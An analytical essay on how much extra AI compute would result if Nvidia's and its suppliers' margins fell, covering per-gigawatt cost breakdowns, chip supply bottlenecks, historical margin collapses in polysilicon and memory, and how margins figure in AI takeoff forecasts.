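Nvidia's own figures imply that it receives an even larger share. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 gigawatts of OpenAI's Ohio campus would include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, converts this to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt and compares it with the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang has cited for a complete site. At the midpoints, Nvidia would receive about 75% of the total spending.

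That revenue is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. A Rubin rack costs about $108,000 per accelerator, so Nvidia seems to be counting almost everything in the rack, and probably the network between racks, as its own sales. Burke cautions that all these inputs come from the vendor.

| Breakdown | Whole site, per gigawatt | Nvidia's share | Gain without a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, citing SemiAnalysis, 2025 | $50 billion | 44% | 1.5 |
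| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | 42% | 1.5 |
| Liu, 2026 | $47 billion | 59–69% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Nvidia's figures, 2026 | $50–60 billion | about 75% | 2.3 |

The total cost per gigawatt seems to have changed less than the share. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) still used $50 billion per gigawatt in August 2026. For a site full of Rubin racks, 1.5 is probably too low, and a figure near 2 is more plausible. Nvidia's figures are best treated as an upper limit, because the company has reason to emphasise to investors how much it sells per gigawatt.

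### The LessWrong exchange about a one-time gain

In his post, Nesov estimates that the raw speed of the largest AI training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more on each one. Unless AI earns far more money by about 2029, he expects that spending to level off. Training compute would then grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

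A commenter argued that falling margins would help, and expected a fourfold one-time gain as Nvidia's margin gradually went down. The commenter combined this with 5% a year from cheaper manufacturing and 25% a year from faster chips of the same area. Over the 20 years to 2045, a fourfold gain adds about 7% a year:

1.07 × 1.05 × 1.25 ≈ 1.4

The result matches Nesov's trend, but only because the commenter applied the fourfold gain to all spending on compute. With a gain of 1.5, margins would add 2% a year and the total would be 1.34.

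Nesov made this objection himself, replying that Nvidia's margin was only about 25% of the cost of a data centre and would not fall to zero. But the dollar figures in his reply imply a higher share. A 75% margin on $22 billion is $16.5 billion, or 33% of the $50 billion cost. The share would be 25% only if the margin were 57%.

The 25% probably comes from a different calculation. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), another LessWrong post, starts with $20 billion of Nvidia servers per gigawatt. At a 70% margin, Nvidia's profit is $14 billion, or $2.8 billion a year when spread over a five-year contract between an AI company and a cloud provider. That is about a quarter of the AI company's annual payments. Those payments also cover electricity, maintenance and the cloud provider's profit, so Nvidia's profit is a smaller share of them than of the construction cost.

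Elsewhere in the discussion Nesov put avoidable chip margins at 60% of a training system's cost at most. He was considering a system of 100,000 H100s, with these costs per chip:

| Item | Cost per H100 |
|---|---|
| Server | $33,800 |
| Networking | $10,200 |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | $5,000 |
| Total | $49,000 |

If 90% of the server's price were margin, the avoidable part would be about $30,400, or 62% of the total, and the same money would buy 2.6 times as much compute without it. Nesov chose 90% as an extreme case. He uses the same server price as SemiAnalysis, $270,000 for eight H100s, but SemiAnalysis estimated a gross profit of 70%. At that margin the avoidable part falls to 48%, and the same money would buy 1.9 times as much compute. If Nvidia also supplied the networking at a 70% margin, the avoidable share would rise back to a little over 60%, so Nesov's ceiling is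 not unreasonable for a site where Nvidia supplies everything.

Nesov's conversion into time, which gives 2.8 years, is also sound. Removing 60% of the cost gives 2.5 times as much compute, which takes 2.7 years to reach at a growth rate of 1.4 times a year. Removing 62% gives 2.9 years.

| Claim | What the margin is a share of | Share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's fourfold gain | Price of Nvidia's products | 75% | 4.0 |
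| Nesov's 60% ceiling | All-in cost of an H100 system | 60% | 2.5 |
| Nesov's dollar figures | Construction cost of a one-gigawatt site | 33% | 1.5 |
| Nesov's 25% | Probably a five-year bill for rented compute | 25% | 1.3 |

Another commenter expected data-centre costs to fall by 30% to 60% if most of Nvidia's margin disappeared, depending on the share spent on GPUs. The same money would then buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute, a range that covers most of the estimates for a whole site.

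### Adding the suppliers' margins

Also removing the margins of memory makers and TSMC has a large effect on the cost of the accelerator but a small one on the cost of the data centre. Resource cost is about 45% of the B200's unit cost. If that ratio holds for everything Nvidia sells, customers could buy about 9 times as much at resource cost, compared with 4.0 times at Nvidia's cost.

In the $50 billion site, the cost of Nvidia's products would fall from $5.5 billion to about $2.5 billion. The site would then cost $30.5 billion, and the gain in compute would rise only from 1.5 to 1.6 times, because little cost is left in the chips once Nvidia's margin is removed. On Nvidia's own figures for a gigawatt, the same step raises the gain from 2.3 to 3.0 times, because its products make up more of the site.

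Bernstein's breakdown supports the smaller effect. Bernstein estimated that foundries and memory makers each received 3% to 4% of the cost of a data centre in 2025. Even if 60% of their combined share had been margin, removing it would have saved only about 4% of the total. Memory has become much more expensive since then, so the saving would be larger for a Rubin site.

The makers of generators, transformers and cooling equipment earn margins too. If, hypothetically, 30% of the remaining $28 billion were margin, removing it would cut the site's cost to about $22 billion and raise the gain to 2.3. This is more an accounting limit than a forecast, since it would require every firm involved to sell at cost.

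### Electricity and other running costs

Running costs reduce the gain, because a data centre with more accelerators also needs more electricity, but they matter less than one might expect.

Epoch AI models the annual cost of a US site with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and an extra 14% for cooling and other overheads:

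1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

This is about 7% of the site's total annual cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion. Liu and Bernstein both put the electricity bill at $1.3 billion a year, which is the cost of drawing one gigawatt continuously at Bernstein's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Maintenance, staff and taxes are extra. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* puts all running costs at $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion a year.

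Epoch AI combines these with the cost of construction by spreading each purchase, including the cost of capital, over its useful life. Computing equipment costs 24% of its purchase price each year, and buildings cost 13% because they last longer. The table applies these rates to Nesov's $50 billion site, with $2 billion of running costs.

| Annual cost | With today's margins | Without Nvidia's margin | Without suppliers' margins either |
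|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's products | $5.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Other computing equipment | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Buildings and power systems | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Running costs | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total | $12.3 billion | $8.3 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Gain | | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The gains are the same with running costs included as for construction alone. Running costs reduce the share of spending that goes to Nvidia, but its products wear out sooner than the buildings, which raises that share by about as much. The useful life of the hardware has a larger effect than the electricity price, and companies that replace their chips more often would gain more from a lower margin. In Epoch AI's model, replacing computing equipment every three years would raise the annual cost from $8.5 billion to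 about $13 billion, and keeping it for seven would lower it to about $7 billion.

Running costs are also minor in Data Gravity's figures for a single rack of B300s. Space, power and cooling account for 17% to 26% of what the buyer spends on the rack over five years.

Google's TPUs offer a rough check on these calculations, because Google does not pay Nvidia's margin. Patel and colleagues estimate that owning and running a TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less than a GB200, so the same money pays for 1.8 times as many chips. Each TPU's peak speed is about 10% lower, so the same money buys about 1.6 times as much rated compute. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, so their cost is up to 30% lower and they get up to about 1.3 times as much rated compute. When SemiAnalysis later measured how fast the chips run AI models, the TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the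 B200 and B300.

The comparison isn't exact, because the TPU is a different design and Broadcom still earns a margin on it. But it suggests that a gain of around 1.5 is realistic for a company that avoids Nvidia's margin. Google has already had most of this gain, as Nesov points out, so a fall in Nvidia's margin would raise the whole industry's compute by less than that of Nvidia's customers.

### Gains converted into years of progress

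A one-time gain is easier to judge as the time that ordinary progress would take to deliver it:

years = log(gain) / log(annual growth factor)

The performance per dollar of accelerators has recently grown by about 49% a year. For a whole data centre it grows more slowly, because buildings and power equipment improve more slowly than chips. Nesov compared the full cost of H100 systems with that of GB200 systems two years later and found that performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.42 a year. The table therefore shows results for both 49% and his rounded figure of 40%.

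| Margins removed | Gain | Years at 49% a year | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia's products alone** | | | |
| All but a 20% operating margin | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| All operating profit | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| All gross margin | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| All gross margin, suppliers' included | about 9 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| **$50 billion site, $22 billion of it Nvidia's** | | | |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
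| Nvidia's and suppliers' gross margins | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| **Site at Nvidia's own 2026 figures** | | | |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia's and suppliers' gross margins | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Eliminating Nvidia's margin entirely would increase the compute a data centre's budget buys by as much as one to two and a half years of ordinary progress. In a more realistic case, Nvidia would keep a 20% operating margin. Spending on its products at the $50 billion site would then fall from $22 billion to about $9 billion, and the same money would buy 1.35 times as much compute. If compute per dollar grows 40% a year, ordinary progress would deliver the same gain in about eleven months.

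On some tasks, a new generation of chips can raise performance per dollar by more than selling the old chips at cost would. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, report that Rubin delivers five times the performance per dollar of the GB200 when running the language model DeepSeek R1. They used engineering samples and only one model, and other workloads may gain much less.

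### Why the gain comes only once

Removing a 75% margin raises the share of the price that covers costs from 25% to 100%, but this gain can happen only once. Any further improvement in performance per dollar has to come from better designs and cheaper manufacturing, as it did before.

Suppose that a data centre's performance per dollar grows by 40% a year, and that Nvidia's margin disappears during the first year, which raises performance per dollar by a factor of 1.5.

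| Year | Margin unchanged | Margin disappears in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 140 | 210 |
| 2 | 196 | 294 |
| 3 | 274 | 412 |

If the margin disappeared within a year, buyers would get 110% more compute per dollar that year, and growth would then return to 40%. They would continue to get 1.5 times as much compute per dollar as they would have with the margin. If the margin took five years to disappear, growth would be about 52% a year until then and 40% afterward. Projecting the 52% rate forward another five years would overestimate compute per dollar by nearly 50%.

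The trend in performance per dollar may already include some of the gain from lower margins. Most of the improvement from the H100 to the B200 came from a fall in Nvidia's gross profit per unit of speed, so adding the full gain to a trend measured over those years would count part of it twice. Nesov makes the broader point that much of Moore's law may consist of factors that each looked like a one-time gain, so it is risky to pick one out and add it separately.

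Lower margins could also slow later growth if they left less money for research. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that chips keep improving only because the industry spends ever more on developing them. Nvidia's margin could fall a long way before this became a problem, but not far enough to give buyers the full fourfold gain.

The timing of the gain also affects the shape of a forecast. Nesov notes that if margins fell before 2030, companies would build larger training systems with the same money, and more of the total growth would happen in the 2020s. A 1.5-fold gain that came later would save a little over one of the 22 years he expects the next 2,000-fold increase to take.

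## Whether a takeoff would squeeze margins, and whether more chips would follow

Lower prices would put more accelerators in data centres only if manufacturers could make more of them. In a takeoff, demand for compute would probably exceed what factories could produce for several years. Margins could therefore rise before they fell, and the extra chips would arrive only as fast as suppliers could build new production lines.

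### Ten million accelerators

Suppose the world's factories can make at most ten million accelerators a year, and each costs $6,400 to build and sells for $35,000. Buyers spend $350 billion a year. If the designer halves its price, buyers save $175 billion but still get ten million accelerators, because the factories can't make more.

A single company limited by a budget of $35 billion could afford one million accelerators at the old price and two million at the new one. But factory capacity limits the world's supply, so the company gets its second million only if other buyers get a million fewer. At half price, nearly all of those buyers will want more chips too. The designer then has to ration its chips, and the customers it favours could rent them out at close to the old rate.

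Who gets the chips still matters for a takeoff. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, projects that the leading AI company's share of the world's AI compute grows from about 5% in 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. That would give the company three to four times as much compute even if the world total did not grow. A price cut could help AI developers outbid companies that use accelerators to rank advertisements, but a high price can also direct chips to developers if they expect to earn the most from them.

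Capacity is not completely fixed either, because TSMC can give accelerators wafers meant for phones. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that a quarter of the phone industry's 2026 wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process could make about 0.7 million more Rubin accelerators. Fubon Research expected Nvidia to supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. The phone wafers would add about 9% to that, if Nvidia could also find the memory and packaging. Accelerator designers win such wafers partly because they can pay more than phone makers, which is easier when their margins are high.

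### Why a surge in demand could raise margins first

If AI systems became good enough to do most AI research, an accelerator might be worth twice as much to a developer. If output could not rise above ten million accelerators, buyers could bid the price up from $35,000 to $70,000. The unit cost would still be $6,400, so the gross margin would rise from 82% to 91%. Buyers would spend an additional $350 billion on the same number of chips, and all of that increase would be scarcity rent.

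Milder versions of this have already happened. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that rental prices were still rising for Hopper accelerators, which were almost two generations old. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to July 2026, while its adjusted gross margin rose from 72.5% to 75.0%, though many things affect that margin.

The most constrained layer of the supply chain can charge the most, according to a Stanford course page on the AI economy, so the designer does not necessarily keep the rent. The next table uses hypothetical capacities to show how the constraint can move from one layer to another.

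| | Before | After memory makers expand |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, enough for | 10 million accelerators | 13 million |
| Packaging, enough for | 12 million | 12 million |
| Logic wafers, enough for | 15 million | 15 million |
| Accelerators built | 10 million | 12 million |
| Scarcest input | Memory | Packaging |

Before memory output rises by 30%, each additional set of memory stacks allows one more accelerator to be sold, so memory makers can demand a large part of the profit on it. Afterwards, there is only enough packaging for 20% more accelerators, and a million sets of stacks go unused. The price of memory falls, and the packaging company can charge more. Buyers may pay as much as before for each accelerator.

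Real bottlenecks have moved in much the same way. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia could get all the wafers it needed for the H100 in 2023 because weak demand for PCs and phones had left more than 30% of TSMC's capacity on that process family idle. Packaging was the tightest constraint by late 2024, and HBM replaced it in 2025. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to tighten next.

Chiam and colleagues think logic had already become the main bottleneck by early 2026. Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as do the processors and switches around the accelerators in a Rubin rack. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products will take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC cannot quickly add machines because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space they need. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen,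 2026) reported in September 2026 that both processes and CoWoS packaging were still in short supply.

If wafers and memory are both short, extra supply of one adds few accelerators until the other catches up. How the suppliers divide the rent then depends on how hard each bargains. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that prices for the process were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year. If TSMC's margin on those wafers was 66% before, the increase would bring it to about 70%. Memory makers have raised their margins much more, so the scarcest supplier captures rent only to the extent that it chooses to raise its prices.

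### How high margins pay for new factories

High margins give companies the money to relieve a shortage. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments is the largest example. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule: $69 billion by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later.

The amount for fiscal 2028 is close to everything Nvidia expects to need. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, and it expects 75% growth the following year:

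$424 billion × 1.75 ≈ $742 billion

At a gross margin of 72.5%, goods that sell for $742 billion would cost Nvidia about $204 billion. Its commitments come to about the same amount. This is partly a coincidence, because some of them are for capacity rather than goods, but Nvidia seems to have promised in advance to buy most of its supplies for the year.

Only a company with a high margin could safely commit to buying this many parts before it knows its sales. Suppose two designers each commit to $200 billion of parts, one expecting a 72.5% margin and the other a 25% margin. The first expects revenue of $727 billion and the second $267 billion. If sales come in 40% below forecast, the first still takes in $436 billion, more than twice its commitment. The second takes in $160 billion, which is not enough to pay for its parts.

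A supplier with a firm order can borrow against it and build, because the customer has taken on much of the risk of a glut. Nvidia also pays some suppliers directly. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced several such agreements:

- Ibiden, a Japanese maker of package substrates, will receive a multibillion-dollar advance for a plant that aims to triple its capacity, with the new lines starting in early 2028.
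- KYEC, a Taiwanese chip-testing company, will receive $1.1 billion for US facilities that should reach volume production in April 2027.
- Amkor, a packaging company, plans to more than quadruple its output of interposer wafers in South Korea by the end of 2028.

Nvidia wants 2.5 times as much substrate capacity within three years, but Fubon expects the company to supply only about 1.5 times as many GPUs in 2028 as in 2026. Much of the new capacity will go into larger packages, since each generation puts more silicon and memory on one substrate.

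The $390 billion overstates the growth in physical supply. Nvidia's commitments were $16.1 billion in early 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達採購承諾衝952億美元 鎖住台積與供應鏈產能*, and much of the recent increase came from memory contracts. If memory prices double, Nvidia has to commit twice as much money for the same number of stacks.

The commitments also help Nvidia keep its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027 and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10. At those prices, the memory for a 288 GB accelerator would cost Nvidia about $7,300 and a competitor about $9,000. But Jensen Huang reportedly worried in August 2026 about how much Nvidia had promised to buy, because the large cloud companies were turning to other accelerators.

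### Why TSMC may still build too little

A manufacturer with the money to expand may not want to. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, the first two years of the generative AI boom. It then rose by 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. C. C. Wei said he was nervous about the investment and that careless spending would be a disaster for TSMC.

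His caution makes sense, because a foundry's costs barely fall when orders stop. But if TSMC builds too little, its customers bear most of the loss. By the B200 estimates, TSMC earns a margin of about $1,200 on the dies and packaging for one more accelerator, while Nvidia earns $28,600. New capacity can therefore look too risky to TSMC even when it is well worth building for the supply chain as a whole.

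A squeeze on Nvidia's margin could therefore lead to more chips if the money went to TSMC. Higher wafer prices would give TSMC a stronger reason to expand, although accelerator prices would not fall for buyers. Nvidia's advances to suppliers have a similar effect without a permanent price rise. Stratechery argues instead for making Samsung or Intel a credible alternative to TSMC, because TSMC would invest more if it feared losing customers.

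### New factories

New capacity is the only route to lower margins that directly increases the number of chips, and it is slow to build. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years. He expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. The memory makers' large new sites are scheduled for similar dates.

Until then, better use of existing factories may be the quickest way to increase supply. If the packaging yield of an accelerator rose from 80% to 90%, the same dies and memory would make 12.5% more working accelerators. AI systems might help engineers find such improvements, and manufacturers can install software on existing production lines faster than they can build new ones. But yields cannot exceed 100%, so raising them would not sustain several years of rapid growth.

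New factories lower margins only if supply grows faster than demand at the current price. In a takeoff, the AI systems running on this year's chips would raise demand for next year's. Capacity could double without margins falling if buyers wanted three times as many accelerators by the time the new lines opened.

### Rival chips

A rival accelerator can limit Nvidia's price, but it needs many of the same inputs. Maruccia reports in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only* that much of TSMC's 3nm capacity goes to Apple and Nvidia, while Broadcom and other designers of custom chips struggle to increase production. A rival that cannot deliver more chips puts little pressure on Nvidia's price, however good its design.

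Wafer allocation can shift within a year or so. Chen reports that Amazon's chip subsidiary has recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity. Those wafers come out of other customers' supply, so total compute grows only if Amazon gets more compute from each wafer than they would have. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the phone wafers that would make 0.7 million Rubin accelerators could instead make about 1.5 million TPU v7s. The TPUs would provide more compute only if one Rubin were less than 2.1 times as fast as one TPU.

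Moving to another foundry would avoid this competition for TSMC's wafers, but Stratechery notes that getting a chip working on a new process takes years. Packaging is easier to move. Some TPU and Trainium chips already use Intel's alternative to CoWoS, and TSMC has at times passed packaging work to Amkor and others.

### AI-written software

Customers stay with Nvidia partly because their software depends on CUDA. An AI system that could translate this software and tune it for another chip would make switching easier. For example, if AI systems cut the cost of adapting the software by 90%, a buyer's switching cost of $10,000 per accelerator would fall to $1,000, and a rival could attract that buyer with a much smaller discount.

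This could happen within months of the necessary AI systems appearing, because it wouldn't require building a factory. The systems would have to write fast code and catch rare errors, since a subtle fault could ruin an expensive training run. Small and medium-sized buyers would gain the most. But Nvidia could use the same systems to improve its own software, and customers would still want its fast connections between accelerators.

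Easier switching would do little to squeeze margins during a severe shortage. If every accelerator sells regardless of its software, easier switching would mainly raise the price of rival chips towards Nvidia's.

### AI companies that buy or become chip makers

An AI company that owns its chip designer no longer pays that designer's margin. Dean expects leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027 and to produce more chips of their own. OpenAI was planning its first in-house chip in early 2025, and Broadcom had delivered the first one by September 2026, so the process took at least a year and a half even with an experienced partner. AI systems might shorten the design work, but TSMC would still need months to make the chips.

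A company that owns one stage of production avoids the margin only at that stage. An AI developer with an excellent chip designer still pays what memory makers and TSMC charge, and during a shortage it also gives up the profit it could make by selling its chips to others. Buying Nvidia would mean paying for its margin in advance, because the purchase price would include the profits its shareholders expect.

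Becoming a manufacturer would take longer, because the company would need a site, machines from ASML and others, and the process knowledge that even Intel and Samsung have struggled to match. Paying an existing manufacturer to expand is more realistic, and customers have reportedly offered to do this with SK Hynix. This would add chips, but most of the gain might go to whichever company had paid for the new line.

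### Price and allocation rules

A government could cap the price of accelerators or decide who gets them first, and it could do so faster than factories could increase output. The US Defense Production Act allows the president to prioritize certain orders, and the government used it in 2020 to obtain ventilators. The law no longer contains the general price controls it had during the Korean War, so a cap on Nvidia's prices would probably need new legislation.

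In the example with ten million accelerators, capping the price at $20,000 each would save buyers $150 billion a year but would not increase the supply of chips. It would also leave Nvidia with less money to finance suppliers. The government could make up for this by paying for new capacity itself, but those factories would take as long to build as any others.

The United States could set Nvidia's price, but it has much less power over the rest of the supply chain. TSMC makes most of its advanced wafers in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory in South Korea. A cap on the accelerator alone would leave those companies free to raise their own prices. Allocation rules can work quickly. When US export controls closed the Chinese market to HBM, US designers soon bought the available supply, but the controls did not increase HBM production.

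### Price umbrellas and shakeouts

In Boston Consulting Group's account of experience curves, a leading firm that keeps its price up while its costs fall creates a "price umbrella", under which competitors with higher costs can still make money. These competitors enter the market and expand until a firm cuts prices to win or defend market share. Prices then fall faster than costs, the weakest firms leave, and margins settle at a lower level.

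Nvidia's margin resembles a price umbrella, under which Google, Amazon and Broadcom have built businesses. BCG's account assumes that new competitors can expand, but these all depend on one foundry and three memory makers. Nvidia's high margin can therefore last until those suppliers have built more capacity.

| Company | Gross margin near the peak | Gross margin near the low |
|---|---|---|
| MEMC, polysilicon and silicon wafers | 50% (2008) | 11% (2009) |
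| First Solar, thin-film solar modules | 54% (2008) | 25% (2012) |
| Suntech, silicon solar modules | 18% (2008) | 12% (2011) |
| Micron, memory | 59% (fiscal 2018) | 31% (fiscal 2020) |
| Micron, memory | 45% (fiscal 2022) | −9% (fiscal 2023) |

### Polysilicon and solar modules

Polysilicon is the purified silicon in most solar panels and computer chips. Demand for panels surged in the mid-2000s because of subsidies in Germany and Spain, and the few companies that made polysilicon could not keep up. The polysilicon spot price rose from roughly $30 a kilogram early in the decade to more than $400 in 2008. Panel prices, which had been falling for decades, stayed near $4 a watt for several years.

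The supplier of the scarce input had a much higher margin than the firms it sold to. MEMC's gross margin was about 50% in 2008, while that of Suntech, one of the largest module makers, was 18%. First Solar's modules used almost no silicon, so its costs were low, but it could sell at a price set by competitors that used expensive polysilicon. Its margin reached 54%.

New polysilicon plants began to open just as Spain capped its subsidies and the financial crisis made solar projects harder to finance. By the end of 2009, polysilicon cost less than $60 a kilogram and modules about $2 a watt. Installations grew from about 7 gigawatts in 2008 to about 30 in 2012, yet margins kept falling because Chinese companies added capacity even faster, often with loans from state banks. Module prices fell below $1 a watt in 2012, and Suntech defaulted on its bonds the following year.

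The polysilicon case is the best evidence that margins can shrink while demand booms. The shortage lasted about four years, slightly longer than it takes to plan and build a chemical plant. But advanced chips are much harder to copy than polysilicon and panels, which dozens of companies could learn to make. A chip shortage that began in 2023 and ended when TSMC's new fabs opened in 2028 or 2029 would last five or six years.

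Long contracts did not protect everyone. In 2006, Suntech agreed to buy silicon wafers from MEMC for ten years, and in 2011 it paid to end the deal. If memory prices fell below the minimum prices in their contracts, Nvidia and the cloud companies would also have to choose between paying more than the market price and paying to end the contracts.

### Memory in 2018–19 and 2022–23

Memory margins have fallen much faster. Micron's gross margin fell from 61% in the quarter ending August 2018 to 27% in the quarter ending November 2019, after cloud companies that had bought heavily paused to use up their stocks. In the next cycle, it fell from 47% in the quarter ending June 2022 to −33% in the quarter ending early March 2023, after sales of PCs and phones slumped. The −33% figure includes a $1.4 billion write-down of unsold stock.

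Neither fall required a new competitor. Memory chips from different companies are largely interchangeable, and a factory costs almost as much to keep idle as to run, so each maker keeps producing and cuts its price when orders fall short. BCG's price umbrella fits solar modules better than memory, because the three leading memory firms dominate their market in both good and bad years.

In both downturns, margins fell because demand was weaker than suppliers had expected. A continued takeoff would have the opposite effect. The memory cases are a better guide to a boom that stalls, when buyers would get cheap accelerators just as they had less use for them. Low margins also discouraged investment. Micron cut its capital spending by more than a third in fiscal 2023, and the industry entered the AI boom with less new capacity than it would otherwise have had.

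### Margins in models of takeoff

Some takeoff forecasts start with money and others with chips:

compute bought = spending × performance per dollar

compute made = chip area made × performance per unit of area

Buyers cannot use more accelerators than factories make, so if the two results disagree, the price must adjust. The table shows this adjustment for a hypothetical seller that starts with a 75% margin and whose cost per unit of performance falls in line with a trend of 1.4-fold growth in performance per dollar. Factories increase the compute they make 2.23-fold during the year, which is Dean's 1.65-fold growth in chip production times 1.35-fold growth in chip efficiency.

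| Growth in spending during the year | Compute growth if the price follows cost | Actual growth in performance per dollar | Margin at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.86-fold | 67% |
| 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 75% |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.1-fold | 80% |
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 0.7-fold | 87% |

When spending triples, a forecast based on money predicts almost twice as much compute as the factories can make, and performance per dollar falls even though the chips have improved. When spending grows only 1.2-fold, capacity catches up and the margin shrinks.

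Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) in effect assumes that chip prices move in proportion to manufacturing cost. It converts spending into compute through performance per dollar, which improves as companies invest in hardware research, and it does not model margins separately. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and says he has not analysed by how much. He adds that the supply of chips would then be the main limit on how many AI systems could run.

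Higher chip rents could weaken Davidson's assumption that an AI system able to do a task will do it more cheaply than a person. He bases this on an estimate that running as much computation as a human brain costs about $10 an hour, using ten older Nvidia A100s that each rent for $1 an hour. If a shortage tripled the rent, the cost would be $30 an hour, more than many workers earn. AI systems would still replace highly paid researchers, but they might not replace lower-paid workers until much later.

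In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a single planner decides how much the economy invests in chips, factories, research and everything else to maximise consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition in the markets for AI and compute. The planner pays no margin because it owns the whole economy, so the money would only move from one part to another. But if a user sets the starting cost of compute from market prices, that cost includes today's margins, and the model has no competition that would later remove them.

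*GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of compute quickly. These slow a takeoff much as a shortage would, but they use up real resources, such as overtime and hurried construction, whereas the scarcity rent in a shortage passes from the buyer to the seller, who can invest it in more capacity.

Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. He bases this forecast on the number of chips and uses prices only to estimate spending. In his estimates, the cost of owning the equivalent of one H100, including the data centre, falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. Chips also do more computing per unit of area each year. Multiplying the two figures gives the cost of an H100-sized piece of silicon, which stays between about $30,000 and $36,000. The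 falling cost of compute in his forecast therefore comes from better chips, with no clear sign of shrinking margins, although he expects competition from in-house chips to slow the growth in spending.

Forecasts based on counting chips can go wrong if they misidentify the bottleneck. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production until 2027. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit it in that period, since AI chips would need at most about 40% of TSMC's combined 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity by then. But the main accelerators all moved to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time, and in early 2026 Chiam and colleagues already considered its wafers one of the tightest constraints. Dean expected wafer limits to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Given the improvement he expected in chip efficiency, the compute made each year would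 then grow about 1.7-fold instead of 2.2-fold.
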